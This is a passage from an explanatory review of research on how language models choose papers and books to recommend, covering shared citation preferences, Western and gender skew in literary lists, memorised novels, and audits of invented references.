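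Combining models also added little variety in a task with no single correct answer. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, had sixteen models interpret psychotherapy cases that clinicians could reasonably read in several ways. They used the similarity of the texts to estimate how many distinct interpretations the models had produced. The estimate was 1.69 for the sixteen models together and 1.43 for repeated answers from a single model. Both numbers are low partly because texts about the same patient with the same required structure will resemble one another even when they disagree. The small difference between sixteen models and one is harder to explain that way.

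### The comparison with experts

To test whether any knowledgeable reader would choose the same papers as the models, Alemohammad and colleagues gave the same panels, with the same details hidden, to eight researchers familiar with knowledge distillation. These experts completed 53 of the 120 prompts. They only had to select papers, not write anything, so Alemohammad and colleagues also reran the models with instructions to return only a list.

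| Selector, on the same 53 prompts | Top-decile share | Baseline | Papers never chosen | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18.9% | 18.7% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Models writing a text | 24.5–31.9% | 18.7% | 8–26 | about 1.7 |
| Models returning a list | 22.9–34.5% | about 18.2% | 6–53 | about 1 |

The experts' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones and overlapped with the leading models' choices about as much as chance would predict. The models had equally strong preferences when they didn't have to write a text.

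However, one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The other seven completed only 12 in total, too few to reveal a shared preference. The comparison is therefore mostly between eleven models and one human. That expert's choices also looked random when the researchers analysed them separately, with a top-decile share of 19.6 percent against a baseline of 19.9 percent. The other seven may still have had strong but different favourites that cancelled out in the pooled result.

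The researchers also estimated how strong a preference the test could have missed. They measured strength as the variance, across papers, of the difference between a paper's chance of selection and the baseline. The experts' choices were compatible with a variance of up to 0.0044, or 7.5 percent of the average model's 0.0584. They call the 0.0044 figure a sensitivity bound, not a formal confidence limit.

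Variance is a squared quantity, so the 7.5 percent makes the experts' possible preference look smaller than it is. Taking square roots puts the average model's preference for or against a typical paper at about 24 percentage points. The experts could have had a preference of about 7 points, roughly a quarter as strong, without the test detecting it.

Experts agree only weakly when they judge research, but more than chance would predict. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the other accepted, which was 35 percent better than random selection. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists similar results on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Manuscript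 reviewers averaged 0.17 across 48 studies, and a study of people rating abstracts found 0.21 and 0.39.

The narrow range of papers may have hidden a preference of this kind, since papers with 50 to 500 citations probably differ less in quality than conference submissions do. The experts also had little reason to prefer one competent paper over another, because they had no argument to support. Or they may have chosen quickly.

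The experts may also have leaned slightly in the same direction as the models. Alemohammad and colleagues scored each paper by how many of its words concerned core methods and how many concerned applications. This score correlated at 0.54 with the models' shared preference and at 0.26 with the experts' choices. With 120 papers, random choices would produce a correlation as large as 0.26 less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers devised the score after the fact, so this evidence is only suggestive. The experiment gives good evidence that models have a much stronger and more consistent preference than one expert did, but it doesn't show that experts have no shared preference.

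### Bias or shared judgment

The models might have absorbed the field's citation habits in training, or they might apply similar standards for what makes a paper worth citing. Alemohammad and colleagues did not determine which, but they established that the preference depends mainly on the content of the title and abstract.

In one test, other models rewrote every title and abstract, and GPT-5 mini made its choices again. For the four rewrites that best changed the wording while keeping the meaning, its preferences correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00. In another test, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different entry, with a different surname, year and set of panels. About 97 percent of the preference moved with the text.

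Even so, the false surnames and years accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's choices. Most of that came from the surnames, which the researchers had assigned at random, so they carried no information about the papers. That part of the preference is clearly bias, though it is small.

The models' preference for papers about theory and core methods over papers about applications is harder to judge. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the papers they favoured most, and a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions was among those they avoided. This preference is sensible for a general review of knowledge distillation, where a paper about the method is usually more relevant than one that applies it to a special problem, but it would serve a reader interested in applications poorly.

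Titles and abstracts help predict how researchers will receive a paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, showed models pairs of papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. GPT-5.4 got 81.6 percent right, counting only pairs it answered correctly in both orders. It may have learned some of those papers' reputations in training. But a smaller model that the researchers trained on citation data got 83.1 percent right on papers from 2025, which came out after the period its training data covered.

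This fits both explanations. A model could predict what a field will cite by learning to recognize good research or by learning what is fashionable, since both attract citations.

Models are also better at coarse judgments than fine ones. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that several models could use titles and abstracts to separate papers that experts had recommended from papers they had not, but did much worse at distinguishing several levels of quality. Choosing among 120 papers of middling fame probably requires finer judgment, so an accurate sense of quality is unlikely to be the only reason the models agree so strongly.

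How a paper is presented may also matter. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models generally gave manuscripts higher scores for confident claims of novelty and lower scores for cautious ones. The rewriting test above would not detect this effect, because a faithful rewrite of a confident abstract is still confident.

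If the preference reflects good judgment, it may do little harm on a technical topic. Someone who misses the papers on speech recognition misses an application of knowledge distillation, not an opposing position. On a contested topic, a shared preference for papers that seem central to the subject could leave out dissenting work, or it could favour the best-known statement of each position. We can't tell which from this experiment. Half of its prompts asked the models to argue a position, and the models showed nearly the same preferences as when they wrote a neutral review. But the prompts didn't specify which position to argue, and the papers didn't divide into opposing camps.

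### When models' papers join the pool

The researchers then repeated the exercise with papers written by the models. Eight models from OpenAI and Google went through twelve rounds, and after each round the researchers added the 120 new texts to the pool. Anthropic's models could not keep to the ten-citation limit over repeated rounds, so the researchers left them out. By the last round, only one paper in twelve was from the original set.

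As the original papers became rarer, the models cited them more often when they appeared. The average rate rose from 33 to 63 percent, although the originals' share of all citations fell to 15.6 percent because the panels contained so few of them. An original paper competes mainly with other originals, so it is cited more often on a panel with few of them, even if the models' preference for originals doesn't grow. The researchers confirmed this by comparing panels within the same round, where most models cited the same paper more often when it had fewer originals to compete with.

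The models agreed much less about the generated papers than about the original ones (a correlation of 0.20 versus 0.68), even though each model still had stable favourites among the generated papers. A shared sense of what makes a good abstract should apply to generated papers too, so the drop favours the explanation that the models absorbed something about the existing literature. The evidence is indirect because the strength of the models' preferences also varied less across the generated papers.

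### Short lists leave more out

In an early trial, Alemohammad and colleagues ran the experiment without the limit of ten. The models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices showed no detectable excess over the baseline.

The selection formula shows how this can happen without any change in preference. Suppose X has a weight of 2, and Y and a third paper each have a weight of 1. A model that chooses one paper picks X half the time and Y a quarter of the time, so X is twice as likely as Y. If it chooses two, the probabilities are 4/5 and 3/5, so X is a third more likely. If it chooses three, all are chosen regardless of preference. On the real panels, a model that cites 10 of 30 papers can choose a favourite up to 3 times as often as the average paper, while one that cites 25 can choose it at most 1.2 times as often.

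A typical reading list is much more selective than 10 out of 30. An assistant asked for five books on a disputed subject may be choosing among hundreds, so even a mild preference could determine most of the list. Asking for 25 might bring in works that a list of five leaves out, and the reader could then choose from the longer list with a purpose in mind.

No one has shown how much longer the list would need to be, because the experiment tested only a limit of ten and no limit. The advice also suits search-assisted lists better than lists from memory. The models in this experiment chose from 30 real papers, but a model working from memory may fill a longer list with works that don't exist.

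## Which novels and authors models name

Literature's canon is older and more familiar than machine learning's, so it shows more clearly whose canon models reproduce. Toro Isaza and Kopp asked four models to name books from memory. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a large (3.3 70B) and a small (3.1 8B) version of Meta's Llama.

The researchers used eight forms of prompt, such as "What are the 10 best classic books?" They wrote six versions of each form, one with no description of the books and five with the descriptions "fiction", "classic", "literary canon", "Western literary canon" and "global literary canon". Nearly all the prompts asked for a specific number of books, from 5 to 100. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the results show how often a title came up across different prompts, not across repeated tries at the same one.

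| Author | Title | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | *Pride and Prejudice* | 652 |
| F. Scott Fitzgerald | *The Great Gatsby* | 489 |
| Harper Lee | *To Kill a Mockingbird* | 443 |
| George Orwell | *1984* | 418 |
| Miguel de Cervantes | *Don Quixote* | 391 |
| Charlotte Brontë | *Jane Eyre* | 371 |
| Homer | *The Odyssey* | 357 |
| Emily Brontë | *Wuthering Heights* | 353 |
| Gabriel García Márquez | *One Hundred Years of Solitude* | 336 |
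| J.D. Salinger | *The Catcher in the Rye* | 322 |

These ten titles are less than half a percent of the 2,238 that the models named, but they account for 13.6 percent of the 30,302 mentions. *Pride and Prejudice* came first for every model. The models gave about 900 answers, roughly a quarter of them to prompts that asked only for books published after 2000, so the novel's 652 mentions come to about one for every answer in which it was eligible.

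Mentions of authors were just as uneven. The average author received 22.5 mentions and the median author 4. Most authors (69 percent) appeared with only one title.

### Gender, ethnicity and nationality

About 58 percent of the distinct authors were men and 41 percent were women. Women's share was highest under the description "fiction," at 45 percent. The models named the average man 1.6 times as often as the average woman, so women received about 31 percent of the mentions.

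About 78 percent of the authors were White, 8 percent Asian, 8 percent Black and 3 percent Latino. Toro Isaza and Kopp assigned these labels from Wikipedia pages, authors' websites and interviews. They labelled an author White if the author looked White and claimed no other identity, a rule they call problematic. On average, the models named White authors' works 1.5 times as often as Black authors' and 1.9 times as often as Asian authors'. The models named few Latino authors, but on average they named those authors' works slightly more often than White authors', probably in large part because of García Márquez.

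Americans made up 52 percent of the authors and Britons 20 percent. The British figure may be too low, because the paper's table lists "English" authors separately, at 11 percent. Some authors have more than one label, so the true share could be from 20 to 32 percent. The models named many American writers, but most of them rarely. Works by Americans averaged only 6.85 mentions, ranking 22nd among the nationalities.

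### Asking for a global canon

A model that lists Western books when asked about "the literary canon" may be interpreting the phrase correctly, since the Oxford English Dictionary's definition refers especially to Western literature. Asking for a "global literary canon" rules out that explanation.

Asking for the "global literary canon" raised the share of authors from outside the West to only about 15 percent. On a looser count, which includes authors with both a Western and a non-Western nationality, the share was 12 percent for "Western literary canon", 14 percent for "literary canon" and 20 percent for "global literary canon". Americans and Britons still made up over 60 percent of the authors. Only two of the ten most-named works, *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and the ancient Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, came from outside Europe and the United States. All four models behaved similarly.

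The models could usually identify the nationalities of the authors they named. When Toro Isaza and Kopp asked for each author's nationality, the three larger models gave 95 to 98 percent of the correct nationalities, and the smallest gave 87 percent. The test didn't cover other authors, so it doesn't show whether the models could have named enough of them to fill a global list.

All the prompts were in English and all the models came from American companies, so the results may favour English-language authors. Prompting in another language might not fix this. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) found that models adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic.

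### Two critics' lists

Toro Isaza and Kopp compare the models' canon with lists from Harold Bloom and William Bennett, who wrote a 1984 report on the humanities in higher education. The paper's text seems to swap the two critics' percentages, so its tables are a better guide. Bennett's table has 33 writers, not counting the Bible and documents such as the US Constitution. Two are women, Jane Austen and George Eliot, and none is from outside the West. Bloom's table has 26 writers, including four women and two Latin Americans, Jorge Luis Borges and Pablo Neruda.

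The models' lists were broader than Bennett's or Bloom's, with many more women and a somewhat larger share of authors from outside the West. Of the ten authors in the table of most-named titles, only Austen, Homer and Cervantes appear in either critic's table. Bennett and Bloom chose many philosophers, poets and playwrights, while the models mostly named novels, including several that American schools often teach. The models still reproduce a Western canon, but it seems closer to that of an American high school than to either critic's.

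### How the baseline changes the verdict

Toro Isaza and Kopp conclude that the models' output is biased compared with the world's population, but acknowledge that other baselines give different results.

| Group | Share of the models' authors | A baseline that makes the models look narrow | A baseline that makes them look broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from outside the West ("global" prompts) | 15–20% | 84% of people | 8% of Bloom's list |
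| Women | 41% | 49.6% of people | About 10% of published authors until 1900 |
| White authors, among Americans | 77% | 58% of Americans | 95% of authors published in the US, 1950–2018 |

The 84 percent figure comes from the International Publishers Association's *International Publishing Data 2023* (2023), which covers 76 countries with a combined population of 6.5 billion. Population is a strict baseline for books because people in different countries and centuries have not had equal chances to write and publish them. It is a better guide to the books people would have published in a fairer world than to the books a model could recommend.

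Counting published books avoids this problem but has others. *The Global Publishing Industry in 2022* (2023), from the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, lists how many ISBNs (book identification numbers) 65 countries registered in 2022. The United States registered 50 percent of the total, close to its share of the models' authors. The United Kingdom registered 2 percent, so British authors look heavily overrepresented by this measure.

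Countries outside the West had about 32 percent of the ISBNs. China, one of the largest users of ISBNs, is missing from the data, and including it would raise the share. But Japan's registrations had nearly quintupled in a year, and if they had been at their 2021 level, the share would have been 24 percent.

ISBN counts also exaggerate the number of titles, because each format of a book gets its own ISBN. WIPO reports 264,722 legal deposits, the copies that publishers give to national libraries, for the United States and 167,000 for the United Kingdom. That is a ratio of 1.6 to 1, compared with 21 to 1 for ISBNs. Both counts cover a single year and include textbooks and cookbooks as well as novels, so neither is a good baseline for a list headed by Jane Austen.

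Translations show which books have found readers abroad. Thomsen (2024) mapped a world canon of short stories by combining his own knowledge with data from UNESCO's translation database and the book-rating site Goodreads. He thinks language models could help identify influential authors whom others have overlooked.

The works available in the most languages include *The Little Prince*, *Pinocchio*, the *Dao De Jing* and *Don Quixote*. Of these four, only *Don Quixote* is in the models' top ten, and seven of those ten works were written in English. Many of the most-translated works are also European, so the models' top ten differs from them more in its share of works originally in English than in its share of Western works.

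American universities often teach Western literature and world literature in separate introductory courses, so how well the models' lists match the books taught depends on the course. The models' ordinary answers would probably look normal beside a Western literature course, but their "global" answers would compare poorly with a world literature course. Toro Isaza and Kopp did not count the works on any syllabuses, so they have no numbers for this comparison.

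Even two measures of success in the same market can give different results. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) cites a study of American, French and German literature in which women were better represented on bestseller lists than among literary prize winners.

Publishing alone could explain the large number of American authors. The result for the "global" prompts is stronger evidence of a narrow canon, because it holds whether the baseline is population or publishing.

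### Which novels GPT-4 had memorised

The pattern may come partly from what models see most often in training. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-4 had memorised 571 works of fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, then removed the name and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family going to plant yams after heavy rain, and GPT-4 correctly named him as Okonkwo.

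The passages contain almost no clues to the answer. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6 percent. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has memorised parts of the book.

| Group of books | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% |
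| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4 got 98 percent of the names right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 percent for the first Harry Potter book and 62 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*. To see whether these scores depended on how often a book appeared online, Chang and colleagues searched Google, Bing and two large collections of text for ten-word strings from each book. For books from before 1928, GPT-4's scores correlated with the number of matches at 0.70 to 0.84. For later books, which have fewer copies online because of copyright, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.41. The researchers suspect that a book's popularity explains both how often it appears online and how many of its names GPT-4 gets right.

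Models don't always recommend the books they have memorised best. *Alice* and Harry Potter had the two highest scores, but neither is among the ten titles in Toro Isaza and Kopp's table. How much people write about a book, and the kinds of list they put it on, probably matter more than how many copies of its text are online.

Different models seem to have memorized the same texts best. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tested 56 models on 37 popular texts and ranked the texts by how accurately each model could predict them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.906. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models accurately recall people and events prominent in richer countries, but often omit or invent their counterparts elsewhere.

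Later training can also give models shared favourites. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found the same 11 words, including the name "Elias" and words for lighthouses and clockmakers, in 88.3 percent of them. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they appear in preference data, the examples developers use to teach models which answers people like better. The study covers story writing rather than book recommendations, but it shows that models can share habits that don't come from what is common in books. Toro Isaza and Kopp could not tell how much this kind of training had affected their results.

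### When the user states a background

Toro Isaza and Kopp's prompts gave no information about the person asking. Andre, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, tested how such information changes film recommendations. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, a list of 500 highly rated films and asked it to choose 20 for a user. The prompt described the user in a word or two, or not at all.

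| User | Western films among the 20 |
|---|---|
| No description | 91.3% |
| An American | 94.0% |
| A German | 91.3% |
| A Muslim | 85.3% |
| A Chinese | 48.0% |
| A Japanese | 22.0% |
| An African | 96.0% |

When the prompt didn't describe the user, the model chose about as many Western films as it did for an American or a German. The researchers call the result for "an African" anomalous. They don't report how many of the 500 films were Western. If about 90 percent were, the 91.3 percent would match the list and show no preference. The differences between users are firmer evidence, because the model chose from the same 500 films each time.

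Stating a background can also bring in stereotypes. A smaller Gemma model chose action films 35 percent of the time for a user with no description but only 14.8 percent of the time for "a girl". When the researchers told the 12B model that the user liked action films, its lists for different groups became more alike. This suggests that readers should describe the books they want rather than themselves. Someone looking for West African novels should probably ask for West African novels, since the word "global" had so little effect.

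Models make similar assumptions in other tasks. *LUCid* (2026) found that when an answer depended on where the user lived, and the user hadn't said, models mostly assumed somewhere in the West. But models don't favor the West in every task. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), researchers asked people and six models to choose a successful country and write about it. Each model chose Asian countries at least 57 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people. The models' choices were still narrow. Five of the six never chose an African country, while people did 8 percent of the time.

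### Newer models

The four models that Toro Isaza and Kopp tested are out of date, and no one seems to have repeated their experiment with 2026 models. Evidence from related tasks gives little reason to expect much more variety from newer models. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had models write the first chapter of a literary novel. With a basic prompt, newer models' chapters were not notably more varied than older models'. Adding simple details about an author's life to the prompt increased the variety.

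*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) compared the news articles a model recommended with the ones readers viewed next. The readers viewed 101,026 different titles, but the model recommended only 20,689.

*Insidious by Design* (2026), a small study of models' explanations rather than their reading lists, comes closest to a contested topic. It included the question of how African countries can develop. The models' answers were careful and moderately critical of colonialism, but they mentioned almost no African thinkers.

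## Invented books and papers

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which exist. According to NPR's account, carried by KPBS as *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), the invented books included *Tidewater Dreams*, described as Isabel Allende's "first climate fiction novel". Another was *The Rainmakers*, set in a future American West where artificial rain is a luxury and credited to Percival Everett, who won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for fiction. The real books included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*.

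Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, made the list for "Heat Index", a supplement that King Features, part of the publisher Hearst, sells to newspapers. He used ChatGPT and Claude, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that Buscaglia didn't double-check the results, that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the supplement, and that King Features fired him. A spokesman told the news site 404 Media that nobody at the company that owns the *Sun-Times* reviewed the section before it went to print (quoted in Willison, 2025).

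The invented books suited their supposed authors, so someone who had read both writers below would have had little reason to doubt either title. Andy Weir, who writes science-based thrillers, was credited with *The Last Algorithm*, about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI. Min Jin Lee, whose best-known novel follows a Korean family, was credited with *Nightshade Market*, set in Seoul's underground economy.

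### How a model produces a plausible reference

A model working from memory writes a reference one piece at a time. Asked for a paper on some subject, it might begin with a surname that often appears near that subject, continue with a title in the field's usual vocabulary, and finish with a likely journal and year. If the paper rarely appears in the training text, each piece may be likely given the ones before it but come from a different work. The resulting reference can name a real author and a real journal for a paper that doesn't exist.

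*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* points out that later training, in which people rate the answers, can penalize a model for saying "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed replies. Strict citation requirements may make invented references more common. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims.

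An invented reference can include a working link. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found 33 invented references for which GPT-4o had supplied a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication online. Of those DOIs, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles. A working link is therefore evidence that a reference is real only if the linked article's title matches.

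### An audit of ten models

M.Z. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* is one of the largest tests of how often language models invent references. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models on about 100 topics in four fields. A program searched for each reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title but also on the authors and year. Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 as invented. By that measure, 41.7 percent of the references were invented, with rates ranging from 11.4 percent for GPT-5 mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

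Many references that failed this test were to real papers but contained mistakes. About 58 percent of the failures scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it found 71 of them. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall failure rate to 17.4 percent.

| Model | Invented, strict count | Invented, looser count | Median citations of verified references |
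|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% | 1,132 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 630 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 362 |

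The looser count is more useful to someone looking for something to read, since a slightly wrong title usually still leads to the right paper. The strict count matters more to someone copying the reference into a bibliography.

Newer models weren't always better. OpenAI's rate fell sharply between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, while Anthropic's rose between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the companies' largest models, so the results cover only small and mid-sized ones.

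On the strict count, models invented 26.6 percent of references in AI and language technology, 39.4 percent in biomedicine, 41.8 percent in climate and environmental science, and 50.1 percent in structural engineering. Naser suggests that the order reflects how much of each field's literature is in the training text. AI researchers post much of their work online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

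In the audit, models invented 74.1 percent of references when Naser asked for recent work and 55.0 percent when he asked for seminal work. These two rates can't cover the whole collection, because the overall rate of 41.7 percent is lower than both.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but its appendix suggests a reason. Only the prompts that asked models to name papers from memory came in "recent" and "seminal" versions. Other prompts supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to pick five, and those picks also count toward the overall rate. If the two higher rates cover only the from-memory prompts, they are closer to what a person would get by asking a model for a reading list without supplying any papers, though they still use the strict count. The from-memory prompts told models to list at least eight papers, but also to cite only papers they were confident existed.

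All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some came out after a model's training data ended. The *Sun-Times* list fits this pattern, though it is only one list, as the three real books that KPBS names came out in 1954, 1957 and 2012.

In a control condition, Naser instructed the models not to cite any papers, and none of their 3,030 answers contained a reference. This shows only that the models followed the instruction. It isn't enough to support his conclusion that models invent references only because people ask for them.

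### Accuracy and fame

All ten models favoured well-known papers, some much more than others. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano invented the least on the strict count, and the real papers they named had the most citations. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 named the least famous papers and had two of the higher invention rates.

The link depends on those four models and does not appear among the other six. GPT-4o mini and Haiku 3.5 invented more references than DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, yet the real papers they named were slightly more famous. On the looser count, GPT-5 nano also drops from second place to fifth. The experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier gives some independent support for the link, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had both the fewest unmatched references and the strongest preference for highly cited work.

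One possible reason is that a model can avoid inventing references by naming only works it has seen many times. The two GPT-5 models gave about 3,300 and 3,600 references, while each of the others gave at least 6,800 for the same prompts. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. A model trained this way would make fewer mistakes, but it would also leave out more of the works it has learned only partially, which are mostly the less famous ones.

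The real references from Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 were less famous, but that does not make these models better guides to obscure work, because about half of everything they named failed the strict test. On a contested topic, a reader could get a reliable list of the best-known books from one model and a more varied but less reliable list from another.

### What agreement between models filters out

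Naser found that keeping only the references that several models name removes most invented ones. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5 percent matched a real paper, compared with 87.4 percent of those that two models named and 95.6 percent of those that three or more named. Models can name the same real paper because each model's training text mentions it, but two models are unlikely to invent the same title.

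The filter also removes real works, because 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model names are real. Suppose at least three models name each of 60 titles, and only one model names each of another 200. The filter keeps the 60, of which about 57 are real, and discards the 200, of which about 33 are real. The reader gets a list with only about three invented titles but loses more than a third of the real works. These counts are hypothetical, but most pairs of models in the audit shared fewer than half their titles. The true loss may be larger, since some titles that failed the strict test were real papers listed with errors.

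Naser doesn't report how many citations the discarded papers had. They are probably less famous on average, because several models can recall a work that appears often in training text. Models from different companies also tend to choose the same real papers, so the filter can discard a real work because they rarely choose it. On a contested topic, the filter could remove a little-known critic's book along with the invented ones.

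Asking one model the same question three times works in a similar way. Of the titles that came up at least twice, 88.9 percent were real, compared with 28.6 percent of those that came up once. Keeping only the repeated titles therefore also discards some real works. Looking up each title in a library catalogue or a database takes longer but doesn't penalize obscure works.

### Less familiar subjects and poorer countries

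If models invent references where the training text is thin, readers interested in less studied subjects should get more invented references. Linardon and colleagues tested this within a single field. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments, and then searched for all 176 references by hand.

| Disorder | Invented references |
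|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Depression is the most studied and best known of the three, so the result fits the explanation. But each disorder had only two reviews, and references within one review aren't independent. The narrower topic also didn't consistently raise the rate of invented references. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46 percent of the references in the review of digital treatments and 17 percent in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate.

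The evidence on countries is harder to interpret. Naser's audit cites *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that models invented more than 80 percent of references about lower-income countries. But that paper compares the natural sciences with the humanities, not countries. It examines 102 references from GPT-3.5 and finds that about three-quarters of those in each field existed. The researchers also excluded sensitive or controversial topics, so their results are weak evidence about contested ones.

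In *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025) asked four models for journal articles, with DOIs, about how people in each of ten countries look for and use information. More than 80 percent of the DOIs failed for the three lower-middle-income countries, India, Kenya and Bangladesh, compared with about half for the United Kingdom and South Korea. The study included no countries from the World Bank's lowest income group.

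A failed DOI doesn't mean that the article is invented, though, and the researchers didn't check whether the articles existed. Mugaanyi and colleagues found that 42 of 47 DOIs in the humanities were wrong but only 11 of the 47 works did not exist, so at least 31 real works had a wrong DOI. This mismatch may be greater for poorer countries, where many journals don't register DOIs. The prompts required a DOI for every article, so a model that correctly named a Kenyan article without one would still have had to make one up. The study shows that references about these countries are harder to trace, but not how many of the works are invented.

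The misplaced credit in Naser's audit is an example of a common error, citing a real paper for something it doesn't contain. Checking that a work exists won't catch this. A reading list can have the same fault if it describes a real book as defending a position its author rejects.

### From chatbots to published papers

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short student papers on 42 topics, including some contested ones, such as the pros and cons of molten salt nuclear reactors. GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. Among the real references, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had substantive errors.

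People can catch these mistakes before publishing, so the rate in published work should be much lower. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated that rate from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and unusual sources have always made some references impossible to match to a database, so the researchers measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT came out and attributed the later increase to language models.

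By August 2025 the increase amounted to 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, and 0.39 percent on arXiv. It was 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers. It was 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, including many contested topics. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

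Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones hard to notice. Peer review removed few of them. Among bioRxiv preprints that were later published, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Invented references tend to credit established authors. The real references in papers that contain them also leaned toward more productive and more highly cited authors than references in comparable papers did, though the researchers who found this call the evidence suggestive. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers who use language models cite slightly less famous work. But the two groups of researchers may differ, because those who leave an invented reference in a paper have probably copied from a model without checking.

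A second audit found far fewer invented references. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers for *The Lancet* and identified 4,046 as fabricated. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first weeks of 2026. The first study's sample from the same archive averaged about 51 references per paper, so its figure of 0.27 percent equals nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times the second audit's 2026 rate.

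Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues flagged individual references whose titles they couldn't find in any of four databases. The other study estimated an overall increase, which could include some real works that databases don't cover, though its researchers consider the estimate a lower bound. The true number is uncertain, but both audits found a steep rise starting around mid-2024.

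### How much search helps

Search gives the model real records to copy from, and some search-assisted products now invent very few references. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine AI tools on questions about surgery. Five invented none: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Grok 3 had the highest rate of invented references, at 34 percent.

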